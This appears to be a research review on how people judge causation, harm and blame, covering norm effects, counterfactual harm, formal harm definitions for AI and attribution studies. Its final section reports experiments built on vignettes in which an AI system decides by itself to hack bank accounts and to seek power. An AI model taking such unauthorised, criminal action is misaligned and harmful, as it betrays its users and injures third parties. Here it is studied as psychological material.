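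The first experiment used a story based on a real criminal case. Lauren runs the special effects at a music festival and launches coloured powder over the crowd, not knowing that it can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured. Some participants read nothing about a rule. Others read that the festival had banned smoking, that it had banned going topless but Mark came in his underwear, or that it had asked everyone to wear a green cap to help break a world record but Mark didn't wear one. All participants rated whether Mark caused the injuries.

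The smoking ban raised Mark's rating a great deal, as in earlier experiments, but the dress code and the green cap raised it too. Participants didn't think he was more likely to have known about the injuries in advance or to have wanted them, and they rated both ideas low.

Güver and Kneer then used two other stories. In one, sparks from a construction site set fire to rubbish bags that Mark has left outside his building. The relevant rule forbids leaving things near the entrance, the unrelated one requires blue bags instead of grey, and the pointless one requires bags to be tied with a sailor's knot, because many sailors live there. In the other, Mark is at a shooting range when a wild boar frightens a hiker, who tumbles down a hill into the path of his bullet. Mark breaks the relevant rule by shooting while the range is closed, the unrelated one by not wearing the required gloves and glasses,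 and the pointless one by sneaking in crisps and a soft drink.

The table shows how much each rule raised Mark's causal rating, measured in Cohen's d. "Separate groups" means each participant read only one version of the story.

| Story and design | Relevant rule | Unrelated rule | Pointless rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival, separate groups | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Festival, two versions side by side | 0.70 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
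| Rubbish bags, separate groups | 1.85 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Rubbish bags, two versions side by side | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Rubbish bags, separate groups, risk judged before the outcome | 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Rubbish bags, separate groups, risk judged after the outcome | 1.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Shooting range, separate groups, risk judged before the outcome | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Shooting range, separate groups, risk judged after the outcome | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

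These results are a problem for the counterfactual view because the bags would have burned just as well with the right knot, and someone who imagines Mark tying it should see that. They are also a problem for the responsibility view because a badly tied knot doesn't make anyone more responsible for a fire.

A defender of the responsibility view might say that participants took Mark to be careless, and so thought he should have foreseen the accident. The last two experiments tested this by asking whether he could have foreseen injuries. People who answered after reading about the accident found it somewhat more foreseeable when he had broken an unrelated or pointless rule. Breaking the rule made no such difference for people who answered before they knew about the accident, but they still later rated him as more of a cause when he had broken it. Güver and Kneer conclude that the difference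 in foreseeability comes from hindsight and can't explain the causal ratings.

They prefer the bias view. In the first and third experiments, none of the rules had a significant effect on causal ratings once the analysis controlled for how much people blamed Mark. This result is consistent with blame inflating causal judgments, but also with people blaming Mark because they thought he caused the harm. Participants rated causation before blame, and this kind of analysis can't establish which judgment influenced the other.

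Some of the rules were also less pointless than Güver and Kneer intended. Mark broke his agreement to wear the green cap, and he may have let down thousands of people when the festival failed to break the record. Someone who shoots without protective glasses may seem careless with guns. The effect of the sailor's knot rule is harder to explain this way, and it was one of the largest for any pointless rule.

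A better reply for defenders of the counterfactual view is that their view depends on what people think would have happened, which Güver and Kneer acknowledge they didn't ask. A rule about how to tie bags might also lead people to imagine that Mark never put the bags out, in which case there would have been nothing to burn. But this reply is hard to reconcile with Phillips and Kominsky's explanation of the gardeners. If people can imagine Benni choosing differently without imagining a different fertiliser, they should be able to imagine a different knot without imagining the bag gone.

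### Comparing cases side by side

If the effect of a pointless rule is a mistake, people might correct it when they can see what the rule changes. Güver and Kneer therefore showed some participants two versions of a story on the same page, one with no rule and one in which the main character broke a rule, and asked them to rate both characters. The effect of the pointless rules almost disappeared. In the festival story, more than 80 percent of people gave identical causal ratings to the man without the green cap and the man in the version with no rule.

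This is a problem for anyone who defends the responsibility view by saying that ordinary people hold rule-breakers more responsible, whatever the rule. Güver and Kneer call this defence the "Anything-Goes View". They object that if people held women more responsible than men for the same act, the view would make that prejudiced judgment correct. A second objection is that most participants judged the two cases alike when they saw both. They may have wanted to look consistent, since the two versions were nearly identical and the one with no rule always came first. But that should have reduced the effect of relevant rules just as much, and it didn't.

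The smoking ban still had an effect of 0.70, and only about a third of participants gave the two smokers the same rating. In the rubbish-bag story, the effect of the relevant rule fell by more than half but remained large. Most people evidently think, even on reflection, that breaking a relevant rule makes someone more of a cause.

The bias view didn't predict this. Güver and Kneer suggest that some biases are hard to overcome, and compare the finding that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as "lives saved" or "lives lost". Kahneman and Tversky found that people were still drawn to their inconsistent answers after someone pointed out the inconsistency. The same may be true of norms, but this explanation weakens the test, because if an effect counts as a bias whether or not comparison removes it, the comparison can't be evidence against the bias view.

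The accountability view also has trouble explaining this result. Participants read both stories and then rated both characters on scales placed one below the other. The view can explain the difference in their ratings only if they understood "caused" in one sense on the first line and in another sense on the next.

### What each view can and can't explain

| View | Explains well | Has trouble with |
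|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Malfunctioning objects, disjunctive cases, double prevention, the effect of imagining alternatives | Unrelated and pointless rules, people's habits, good outcomes |
| Accountability | The difference between Benni and his fertiliser, the results with other verbs, pointless rules | Malfunctioning objects, relevant rules in side-by-side comparisons |
| Responsibility | People's habits, the agent's knowledge, relevant rules in side-by-side comparisons | Unrelated and pointless rules, and objects unless they can be "responsible" |
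| Bias | Unrelated and pointless rules, and why comparison removes most of their effect | Malfunctioning objects, disjunctive cases, relevant rules in side-by-side comparisons |

More than one of these views may be true, because they don't all describe the same step. People could use norms to choose which alternatives to consider, and then give a higher causal rating to someone they want to blame.

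The counterfactual view has the best support for judgments about objects. The lever, the red wire and the music boxes all show norm effects with no one to blame, and the music boxes also show the reversal in disjunctive cases. Judgments about people must involve something more, since participants rate a man as more of a cause of a fire because he tied the wrong knot. The bias view explains this most simply, although the accountability view can explain it nearly as well when each participant reads only one story.

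When each participant in the experiments read only one version, breaking a pointless rule had between about a third and three-fifths of the effect of breaking a relevant one. If a pointless rule can affect causal judgments only through blame, then blame may account for at least that share of the usual norm effect in stories like these. The share could be higher, because people blamed Mark more for breaking a relevant rule. This rough estimate comes from three stories about accidents, and all the participants were in the United States.

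Whether the rest of the effect is a mistake depends partly on what "cause" means, and collecting more ratings may not settle that. Two people can agree that the festival's smoking ban made Mark's cigarette stand out, and that the powder would not have caught fire without the cigarette, and still disagree about whether the ban made him more of a cause.

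## Do people judge harm by what would have happened otherwise?

Few experiments have directly tested whether people judge harm by what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed counterfactual definitions of harm, but Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, point out that nobody had tested such definitions as theories of how people understand help and harm. Much of the relevant evidence is about responsibility, blame or compensation rather than harm itself. Two sets of experiments did ask about harm while varying what would have happened otherwise, and their results support different answers.

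### Helping and hindering

Wu and colleagues used animations like the one Gerstenberg describes, in which a red figure tries to reach a star in time. In their version, the blue figure may want to help or hinder red, and it can move boxes that red can't. Someone who wants to help may still get in the way, as when a young child joins a parent on a shopping trip and slows everything down. To judge whether the child helped, one has to consider how the trip would have gone without the child.

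Their model of responsibility therefore has two parts. The first infers what blue wants by working backwards from blue's moves. If a move makes sense for someone trying to hinder but not for someone trying to help, blue is probably trying to hinder. The second part applies the whether test from the billiard experiments, simulating red's attempt with blue removed. A weighted sum combines the two:

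responsibility = α + β₁ × intention + β₂ × counterfactual

As in the billiard model, the baseline α and the weights come from the ratings themselves.

In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 animations. Fifty of them rated how responsible blue was for red's success or failure. The others rated what blue intended, whether red would have succeeded without blue, or how much effort blue had made. In two of the animations, blue deliberately blocked red's way and red failed. People held blue more responsible when red would otherwise have reached the star than when red would have failed anyway.

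The second experiment had 150 participants and 24 animations of figures who reason about each other. Blue could now hinder red by deceiving it. In one case, blue picks up a box as if to clear the way, then leaves it where it is, so red has to turn back and runs out of time.

The table shows how well the average judgments of intention and of the counterfactual predicted the responsibility ratings, separately and together. All the judgments used scales from 0 to 100, so the weights are comparable.

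| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of intention | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Weight of the counterfactual | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Correlation, both together | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Correlation, intention alone | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Correlation, counterfactual alone | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Both parts improved the predictions in both experiments, but the relative weight of meaning to hinder someone and actually hindering them is not fixed. In the first experiment, intention accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Wu and colleagues found that participants in the second experiment gave answers closer to the middle of the scale, and suggest that people who were less certain about intentions and outcomes differed more in what they relied on. The two sets of animations also differed in many ways, so the weights may depend on which scenes the researchers chose.

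The third experiment tested a different counterfactual, about the victim's beliefs. Blue helped or hindered red twice in the same setting, and red failed the second time. People who watched both rounds rated red's responsibility for this failure at 72.7 out of 100, compared with 44.0 among people who watched only the second. They also held blue somewhat less responsible, at 49.9 compared with 59.5. The researchers predicted the ratings of red's responsibility fairly well (r = 0.79) by simulating whether red would have succeeded after learning the right lesson from the first round. They connect this with victim blaming, which often arises when people think about what the victim could have done differently.

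These experiments show that counterfactuals matter to how people assign responsibility for help and hindrance, but not that people define harm counterfactually. Blue obstructed red but never injured anyone, and participants rated blue's responsibility, which normally depends on intention however harm is defined. They weren't asked whether blue had harmed red when its sabotage made no difference.

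### A game in which the recipient could not have done better

The nonidentity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1984, allows a sharper test. Suppose a government decides to use up natural resources instead of conserving them. Over two centuries, the decision affects who meets whom and which children are born. The people alive in 2200 inherit a degraded environment, but they would never have existed if the government had chosen conservation. The decision leaves none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual comparative account it harms none of them. Most philosophers who write about the problem still feel the decision is wrong.

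One team of researchers recreated part of this problem with the dictator game, a standard economics experiment. Usually, one player, the dictator, receives a dollar and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. The researchers ran this version with 177 pairs of people. They then recruited 176 more dictators for a new version in which each dictator had eleven possible recipients. They matched each recipient in advance to a different amount, from nothing to a dollar in steps of ten cents. If the dictator gave 30 cents, the 30-cent recipient got the money. The other ten took an unrelated survey and never learned about the game.

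In the new version, a recipient who got nothing could not have got more, because any larger gift would have gone to someone else. All the dictators had to pass a short test showing that they understood this.

| | Standard game | Nonidentity game |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift | $0.238 | $0.155 |
| Dictators who kept everything | 32% | 45% |
| Dictators who shared equally | 21% | 12% |
| Players who said that giving nothing harms the recipient | 45% | 19% |
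| Recipients who said their dictator had harmed them | 31% | 16% |
| Dictators who said they had harmed their recipient | 19% | 8% |

The 45 percent are good evidence that some people judge harm counterfactually, because the main rival accounts imply that giving nothing is harmless. On the non-comparative account, an act harms someone by putting them in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or illness. On the temporal account, an act harms someone by leaving them worse off than they were before. A recipient who got nothing was not in a bad state, still had the 50 cents everyone received for taking part, and was no worse off than before the dictator decided. The recipient lacked only the money the dictator could have given. When the researchers made it impossible for the dictator to give any, most of the perceived harm disappeared, as the counterfactual account predicts.

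But 55 percent of players in the standard game did not think that giving nothing was harmful, although it left the recipient worse off than a gift would have. Some may hold one of the rival accounts, and others may distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them, as many philosophers do. Self-interest explains little of the disagreement, since 43 percent of dictators and 48 percent of recipients saw harm in giving nothing. None of the three accounts implies harm in the nonidentity game, but 19 percent still saw harm there. They may have used "harm" to express disapproval of selfishness, much as people may use "caused" to blame a rule-breaker. The researchers suggest that people may not use any single criterion for harm.

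The game resembles the nonidentity problem only loosely. Everyone involved already existed, so when a dictator gave nothing, someone else who would have received a larger gift was worse off. The players were in the United States and the stakes were a dollar, so the results may not extend to serious injuries. The researchers also ran the two games as separate experiments, and their participants may have differed in other ways. Although perceptions of harm fell along with gifts, dictators may have given less for another reason, such as feeling little obligation to one of eleven strangers.

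### Harm that was likely to happen anyway

In the game, players knew exactly what would have happened otherwise. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, gave participants probabilities instead. In their stories, Harry can save two people who will otherwise die, but his plan raises the risk of death for four bystanders. The risk rises from 0 to 25 percent in one version and from 75 to 100 percent in another.

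On the counterfactual comparative account, the two plans should be equally harmful because each adds 25 percentage points to the risk. But 222 people each read one version and rated how harmful the plan was for the bystanders, and those who read that the risk rose to 100 percent rated it clearly more harmful. They were also less willing to endorse it, and the difference in perceived harm statistically accounted for part of the difference in endorsement.

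Another study, with 329 people, varied both the size of the increase in risk and the final risk. Participants rated from −5 to 5 whether Harry should carry out his plan. The average was 1.27 when the final risk was 50 percent and −1.18 when it was 100 percent. Whether Harry added 25 or 50 percentage points made no significant difference. This was also true of the 235 people who correctly remembered both the starting and final risks, so they hadn't overlooked the danger the bystanders were already in.

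People's preferences changed when they compared two plans directly. Participants who read about only one plan favoured raising a group's risk of death from 95 to 100 percent and opposed raising it from 0 to 95 percent. When participants had to choose between doing the first to one group and the second to another, they showed no significant preference, even though the second plan puts four safe people in mortal danger and the first barely changes the prospects of four people who were almost certain to die. In Güver and Kneer's experiments, seeing two cases side by side removed most of the effect of pointless rules. Here it moved people's judgments further from the counterfactual standard, so those judgments are harder to dismiss as careless.

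Only one of these studies asked about harm, and its question was ambiguous. "How harmful is Harry's plan for the four bystanders?" could mean how much worse the plan makes their chances, or how bad their chances will be once he has carried it out. People who took it the second way would give higher ratings to the plan that ends in certain death, whatever they think harm is.

Some evidence also concerns preemption, where a backup cause would have produced the harm anyway. Parkinson and Byrne (2017), in *Counterfactual and Semi-factual Thoughts in Moral Judgements about Failed Attempts to Harm*, asked people about someone who tries to hurt another person and fails. Participants who imagined how things could have turned out worse thought the attacker deserved more blame and punishment than did participants who imagined how they could have turned out the same, or who thought only about what had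 happened. The effect also occurred with accidental near misses, but not when people thought the attacker had a reason for the attempt.

The effect also did not occur when the attempt failed but the victim suffered the harm anyway from another cause. This is probably because the imagined outcome was then no worse than the real one, so comparing them did not make the attempt look more serious. The result fits a counterfactual account of blame, but it is weaker evidence about harm, because the participants judged what the attacker deserved, not what the attacker had done to the victim.

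### Intended harms seem larger

On the counterfactual comparative account, intention doesn't affect the size of a harm. A broken window costs the same to replace whether someone broke it on purpose or by accident. But in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske report that people judged intended harms to be worse than identical unintended ones, even when they had to estimate the harm in money and could earn a reward for accuracy.

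In one of these tests, reported in *A Blame Bias Distorts Our Judgment* (Moyer, 2016), the true damage was $2,862. People who thought the damage was accidental estimated it at $2,753 on average, while those who thought it was intentional estimated it at $5,120, almost 80 percent too high.

This is a clearer mistake than the effect of norms on causal ratings, because a bill for damage has a correct total, whereas nobody can look up how much of a cause Billy was. Ames and Fiske attribute the mistake to a desire to blame, which is also how Alicke explains the norm effect. In Ames and Fiske's first paper, the desire to blame statistically accounted for the whole difference. Researchers had usually inferred this desire from how much people said someone deserved blame, so in a later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske adapted methods from animal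 research to measure the motivation itself.

Intention also affects ratings of less tangible harms. In an experiment on cultural appropriation from *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, the average harm rating was 4.49 when the person had a negative intention, 2.99 when the story gave no intention and 2.32 when the intention was positive. Black participants also saw more harm overall than White participants did (3.76 compared with 2.79). An act done with contempt may leave people worse off than the same act done out of admiration, because contempt can itself hurt. It would therefore be wrong to treat the effect of intention here as an error of the same kind.

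Knowing about a harm may change how people see the victim. Moyer describes a study in which people read about a nurse who unplugged the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* summarises this line of work as showing that people can attribute pain and consciousness to victims who may have neither. Someone who does this will misjudge the harm even if they compare the right two situations, because they are wrong about how well off the victim is in one of them.

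### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

People also care about how an act leads to an injury. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, uses four stories in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. John either pushes the cart, fails to put a rock in its way, puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping, or removes a rock that would have stopped the cart. In half the versions, John knows that Tom is in danger and could easily prevent the injury or avoid contributing to it. In the other half, he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to.

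The researchers asked 240 people whether the story they read was a case of doing, allowing or enabling harm. Another 240 rated how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom, on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty people answered each question about each version. The table shows the most common description and the average compensation rating.

| What John does | Description if he knows | Description if he doesn't | Compensation if he knows | Compensation if he doesn't |
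|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | Doing (80%) | Enabling (53%) | 6.17 | 4.87 |
| Fails to put a rock in its way | Allowing (77%) | Allowing (80%) | 4.27 | 2.63 |
| Puts down a rock that stops Tom escaping | Enabling (53%) | Enabling (77%) | 6.00 | 2.60 |
| Removes a rock that would have stopped the cart | Enabling (37%) | Enabling (63%) | 5.87 | 2.50 |

In all four stories, Tom would have been unhurt if John had acted differently, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that John harmed him equally in each. People nonetheless thought John owed much less when he had merely failed to stop the cart. They treated removing the rock like pushing the cart when John knew about the danger, but like failing to stop it when he didn't.

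Barry and colleagues use two conditions to distinguish doing, enabling and allowing harm. A person does harm if they perform a relevant action and that action starts a complete causal process leading to the injury. They enable harm if they perform a relevant action but the process started elsewhere, and they allow harm if neither condition holds. This is close to Beller and Gerstenberg's account of causal verbs, in which someone can enable an outcome without affecting how it happens, for example by removing a rock from the path of a moving cart.

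Neither account explains why about half the participants said that John "enabled" harm when he unknowingly pushed the cart, even though his push started the whole process. "Doing harm" may have sounded too much like an accusation against someone who had no way of knowing. All the available answers also contained the word "harm", so we can't tell from the experiment whether people think that someone who allows an injury has harmed the victim.

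### Two formal definitions

In 2022, two teams published mathematical definitions of harm that they hoped would be useful for AI systems. Both definitions start from causal models, which are sets of equations specifying how each variable depends on others. Neither simply compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, because that comparison seems to give the wrong answer in some cases.

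Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action, which the person using the definition has to choose. Let y be the actual outcome, y* an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U(y) how good an outcome is for the person affected. Then:

harm = the sum, over every y*, of P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

P(y*) is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given everything that actually happened. Because of the max, only alternatives better than what happened count. Reversing the subtraction gives a matching measure of benefit. The researchers prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its overall advantage over the default.

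They illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The default action is to give no treatment. If the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would have died, the results for 100 patients are as follows:

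| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80 | 80 |
| Patients who recover but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Patients who die but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments save a net 30 lives, so anyone who looks only at survival rates should be indifferent between them. The definition gives treatment 1 an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 an expected harm of 0.1. A decision-maker who subtracts any extra penalty for harm will choose treatment 1.

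Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, but they cite no evidence for this. Whether treatment 2 does harm also depends on facts that a clinical trial can't reveal. If the allergy affected only patients who would have died without treatment, treatment 2 would have the same survival rate but do no harm, so the definition needs a causal model as well as data on outcomes.

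They also prove that under fairly weak conditions, any system that scores actions only by their outcomes will choose needlessly harmful actions after some change in its environment. An action is needlessly harmful if another would have been at least as good overall and done less harm. The proof assumes their definition of harm. To illustrate what such a system could miss, they used clinical trial data to model doses of the drug aripiprazole. In the model, lowering the dose from the most effective level could cut expected harm by 90 percent while reducing the drug's effect by only 2 percent.

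Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms someone if they end up below that level and the act caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation can hold some facts fixed, as in the repair that credits Suzy's rock with breaking the bottle. An act is "strictly" harmful only if, in addition, the alternative would not have left the person worse off. For example, a self-driving car that injures Bob by steering into a fence does him no strict harm if driving straight on would have injured him more seriously.

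### Golf clubs, robbers and sharpshooters

Both definitions can handle a standard objection to the counterfactual comparative account. Alice decides not to give Bob golf clubs that he would have loved. He is worse off than if she had given them to him, so the account implies that she harmed him, but most philosophers think she merely failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues avoid the implication by making "Alice gives Bob nothing" the default action. Her action then matches the default, so the harm is zero. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default is that she hands over the clubs, so keeping them harms him. Beckers and colleagues can also get zero harm in the first case by setting Bob's default well-being at the level he has without clubs, since he doesn't fall below it.

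In each case, the default determines whether Alice harms Bob or only fails to benefit him, and people seem to choose the default based on what they think Alice owes Bob. Likewise, the gardener and the Queen both left the flowers unwatered, but only the gardener was expected to water them. Richens and colleagues say that a default is just a point of comparison and needn't be the right thing to do. If the comparison is with no treatment, a doctor who follows official guidelines by giving treatment 2 still harms a patient who dies of the allergy. But Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the comparison.

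A second choice is how to treat preemption. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. The simple comparison implies that Alice did no harm, just as Billy did none if a vandal was about to smash the horse. Under the definition from Beckers and colleagues, Alice strictly harmed Bob, because two things are true of the case where she doesn't rob him. He keeps his clubs if we hold fixed that Eve didn't rob him, and he is no worse off than he actually was if we let Eve rob him instead. Richens and colleagues reach a similar verdict by ignoring the effect of Alice's robbery on Eve's behaviour.

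Richens and colleagues don't think one should always ignore such effects, and they give two further cases to explain why. In the first, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach Bob, shoots him to spare him the pain. The same equations describe both cases, but they judge that Alice harms Bob only in the first, so they ignore her effect on Eve in that case and include it in the second.

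Beckers and colleagues object that this gives users no guidance on when to use which calculation. Richens and colleagues reply that there are different kinds of harm, just as medical researchers can measure either a drug's direct effect or its total effect. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it also means that the definition can't be wrong about either case, because users have to know the intuitive answer before they choose the calculation.

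Beckers and colleagues leave less to the user, so their definition is easier to test against examples. Richens and colleagues give several examples that they think it gets wrong. In one, a soldier is drowning within range of two enemy sharpshooters. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The soldier would have died either way, so it seems odd to say that the officer harmed him. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have saved him, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him.

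The two treatments are another example. In a related paper, Beckers and colleagues measure harm by comparing what happened with the best available alternative. Some patients who die after treatment 1 would have survived with treatment 2, so treatment 1 does them some harm on this measure. With the figures above, 16 patients in 100 die after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2, and 16 in 100 die after treatment 2 but would have survived treatment 1. The measure therefore rates the treatments as equally harmful, unless some of these deaths are given more weight than others. Richens and colleagues accept that the measure might suit a doctor who could tell in advance which treatment each patient needed, but they argue that it doesn't match what people usually mean by a harmful medicine, which is one that does worse than no treatment.

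Both teams tested their definitions mainly against their own intuitions about cases like these, rather than data on what other people think. The data that exist don't always support those intuitions. A dictator who keeps the whole dollar seems to be in the same position as Alice with her golf clubs, yet 45 percent of players said that such a dictator harms the recipient. This may be because the two cases have different default actions. Alice owns her clubs, whereas the dictator has just received a dollar for nothing, and some players may have thought it was normal to share it. Researchers could test this by asking players what they expected the dictator to do before asking whether keeping the money was harmful. If the players who expected a gift were the ones who saw harm, people would be using norms to choose the comparison for harm, much as they do for causation on the counterfactual view.

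## How do people judge causation when an AI system is involved?

The rule-breakers in the experiments so far were mostly people, and the other causes were simple things such as wires, levers and balls. An AI system doesn't fit either group well. It can work out for itself how to do a task, but a company built it and a user tells it what to do. When it does damage, people can therefore single out the system, the user or the developer as the cause.

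In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied these choices in five online experiments about one incident. A widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants in the UK and US rated each party on four scales from 0 to 100: how much it caused the outcome, how much it was to blame, how far it could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the outcome would have been without it. The last scale applies the but-for test, so a low rating means participants thought the party was necessary for the outcome.

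In the first experiment, Brown asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides that hacking is the best way to do it. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4, compared with 42.2 for Brown. They also blamed the AI more, and thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (16.1) than without Brown (38.3).

Research on how people choose between human causes predicts that they would pick the AI over Brown here, because the AI acted last and only the AI broke the law or intended to hack anything. When participants explained their ratings, 26 percent of the explanations mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20 percent mentioned autonomy, and 18 percent mentioned that a norm was broken.

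### Who chose the crime

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. In one version, Brown orders the AI to hack the bank. Another repeats the first experiment, except that Brown turns out to have wanted the money for a political campaign. In the last version, Brown only tells the AI about his political plans, and it decides by itself to seek power and hack the bank for money.

| | Brown orders the hacking | Brown asks for money, AI chooses hacking | AI chooses goal and method |
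|---|---|---|---|
| Brown as a cause | 82.0 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
| AI as a cause | 62.2 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Blame for Brown | 86.7 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| Blame for the AI | 47.4 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| Likelihood without Brown | 24.0 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Likelihood without the AI | 21.8 | 19.0 | 29.1 |

When Brown ordered the hacking, people rated him as more of a cause than the AI, although they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI. The but-for test therefore can't explain the difference in ratings. Closeness to the outcome can't explain it either, because the AI made the transfers and so was closer. Norm-breaking doesn't obviously explain it, since both did something illegal.

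People judge a chain of human agents differently. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants thought a victim's death was less likely without the first agent (14.8 percent) than without the second (22.6 percent), but they tended to rate the second as more of a cause. People seem to see an AI that carries out an order as less of a cause than a person in the same position.

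Carro and Lagnado expected the AI's rating to keep rising as the AI made more of the decisions. The rating rose when the AI chose the crime, but didn't rise further when the AI also chose the goal. People may care mainly about who chose the illegal method, rather than how independent the system is overall. The rating was also already close to 80, so it had limited room to rise.

### The same act by a person and by an AI

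The third experiment swapped the roles of Brown and the AI. The AI tells Brown either to hack the bank or just to make money, and Brown does the hacking. The table compares the causal ratings from the second and third experiments.

| Role | When a person does it | When an AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Carries out the order | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Asks only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
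| Chooses to hack and does it | 92.7 | 79.5 |

In every row, the same act got a higher causal rating when a person did it than when an AI did. Estimates of how likely the losses would have been without each role did not differ significantly between the two sets of stories, so they can't account for the gap. But the ratings come from separate groups of participants, and the swapped stories are odder, because the AI wants money for its own political campaign and is described as "rogue" in the version where it orders the hacking.

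Carro and Lagnado favor perceived autonomy as the explanation. An AI that follows an order seems to have had little choice, so people trace the crime back to whoever gave the order, whereas a person who receives the same order from an AI could have refused. This is close to Hart and Honoré's principle that a voluntary human act is a good candidate for a cause. However, the experiments didn't measure how much autonomy or control participants thought each party had.

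Norms might explain some of these results without treating autonomy as a separate factor. If people expect an AI to do as it is told, its obedience is normal and Brown's criminal order is the abnormal event. If they don't expect a man to hack a bank because a chatbot told him to, his obedience is abnormal, and supersession should reduce the causal credit given to the AI that ordered it. Norms are less able to explain why a person who chooses to hack gets a higher rating than an AI that makes the same choice, because the choice is abnormal for both.

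One could test the two explanations with a story in which a filter that normally blocks illegal requests has failed. The AI's obedience would then be abnormal, but the AI would be no more autonomous than before. If people rated the AI as more of a cause in this story, norms would be at least part of the explanation.

### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

The fourth experiment added the system's developer. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer finds in testing that the system can suggest ways to attack banks but releases it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, the developer has not done enough security testing, and Brown goes shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised.

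Participants gave the developer a high causal rating in both versions (77.9 and 81.8). When the AI chose to hack, the developer's rating was not significantly different from the AI's, and people blamed the developer more. Carro and Lagnado think this goes against the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody will be responsible for what autonomous systems do. The ratings show that people readily find a human to hold responsible, but they can't show whether that person deserves it.

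When the AI chose to hack, adding the developer lowered Brown's causal rating from 50.9 in the second experiment to 38.1. The AI's rating fell from 79.5 to 73.3, but this change was not significant. When Brown ordered the hacking, his rating did not fall. This resembles supersession, since the developer's norm violation lowered Brown's rating only when Brown had not ordered a crime himself.

The evidence for this is weak. The statistical analysis did not find that Brown's rating fell significantly more than the AI's. The fourth experiment also differed by leaving out Brown's political campaign. The first experiment left it out too, so it is a closer comparison. Brown's rating there was 42.2, only about four points higher than with the developer. There is also reason to be cautious about small differences, because some of the reported numbers don't add up. For example, Carro and Lagnado recruited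 159 people for the second experiment but list groups that total 162.

The developer's presence had a larger effect on the counterfactual ratings. When Brown ordered the hacking, people now rated the likelihood that the losses would have happened without him at 58.8, up from 24.0, but still gave him a causal rating of 85.7. They may have assumed that if a system with this ability was on the market, someone else would have given it the same order. If so, they treated the story as a case of preemption, like Suzy's rock.

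The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans the steps and a tool that carries them out. When the AI chose to hack, Brown's causal rating was 25.0, about half his rating in the second experiment and well below the 42.2 in the first, although he made the same request in all three. Participants rated the tool at 78.4 and the language model at 68.7. When Brown ordered the hacking, dividing the AI did not significantly change his rating.

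People rated each party on its own scale, so Brown's rating did not have to fall when the AI was divided. They may have spread causation over more parties, or the longer description may have drawn their attention away from him and toward the AI. Either way, two accurate accounts of an incident could lead readers to judge the user differently just because one describes the software in more detail. Carro and Lagnado also report that dividing the AI reduced its own causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The average for the two parts is 73.5.

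### Automated vehicles

People rate a human who hacks a bank as more of a cause than an AI system that does the same, but they often rate automated cars as more of a cause of crashes than human drivers. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 2021) gave 198 people six stories in which a driver's mistake leads to a crash. Each participant read either about human drivers or about automated cars. Participants rated the automated cars higher on both causality and blame, in both simple and complex traffic situations.

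Other experiments on blame had similar results. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues tested 2,647 people and found that they blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers when the story gave no details of the accident. In the first study of *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people blamed the automated vehicle more in five of six scenarios.

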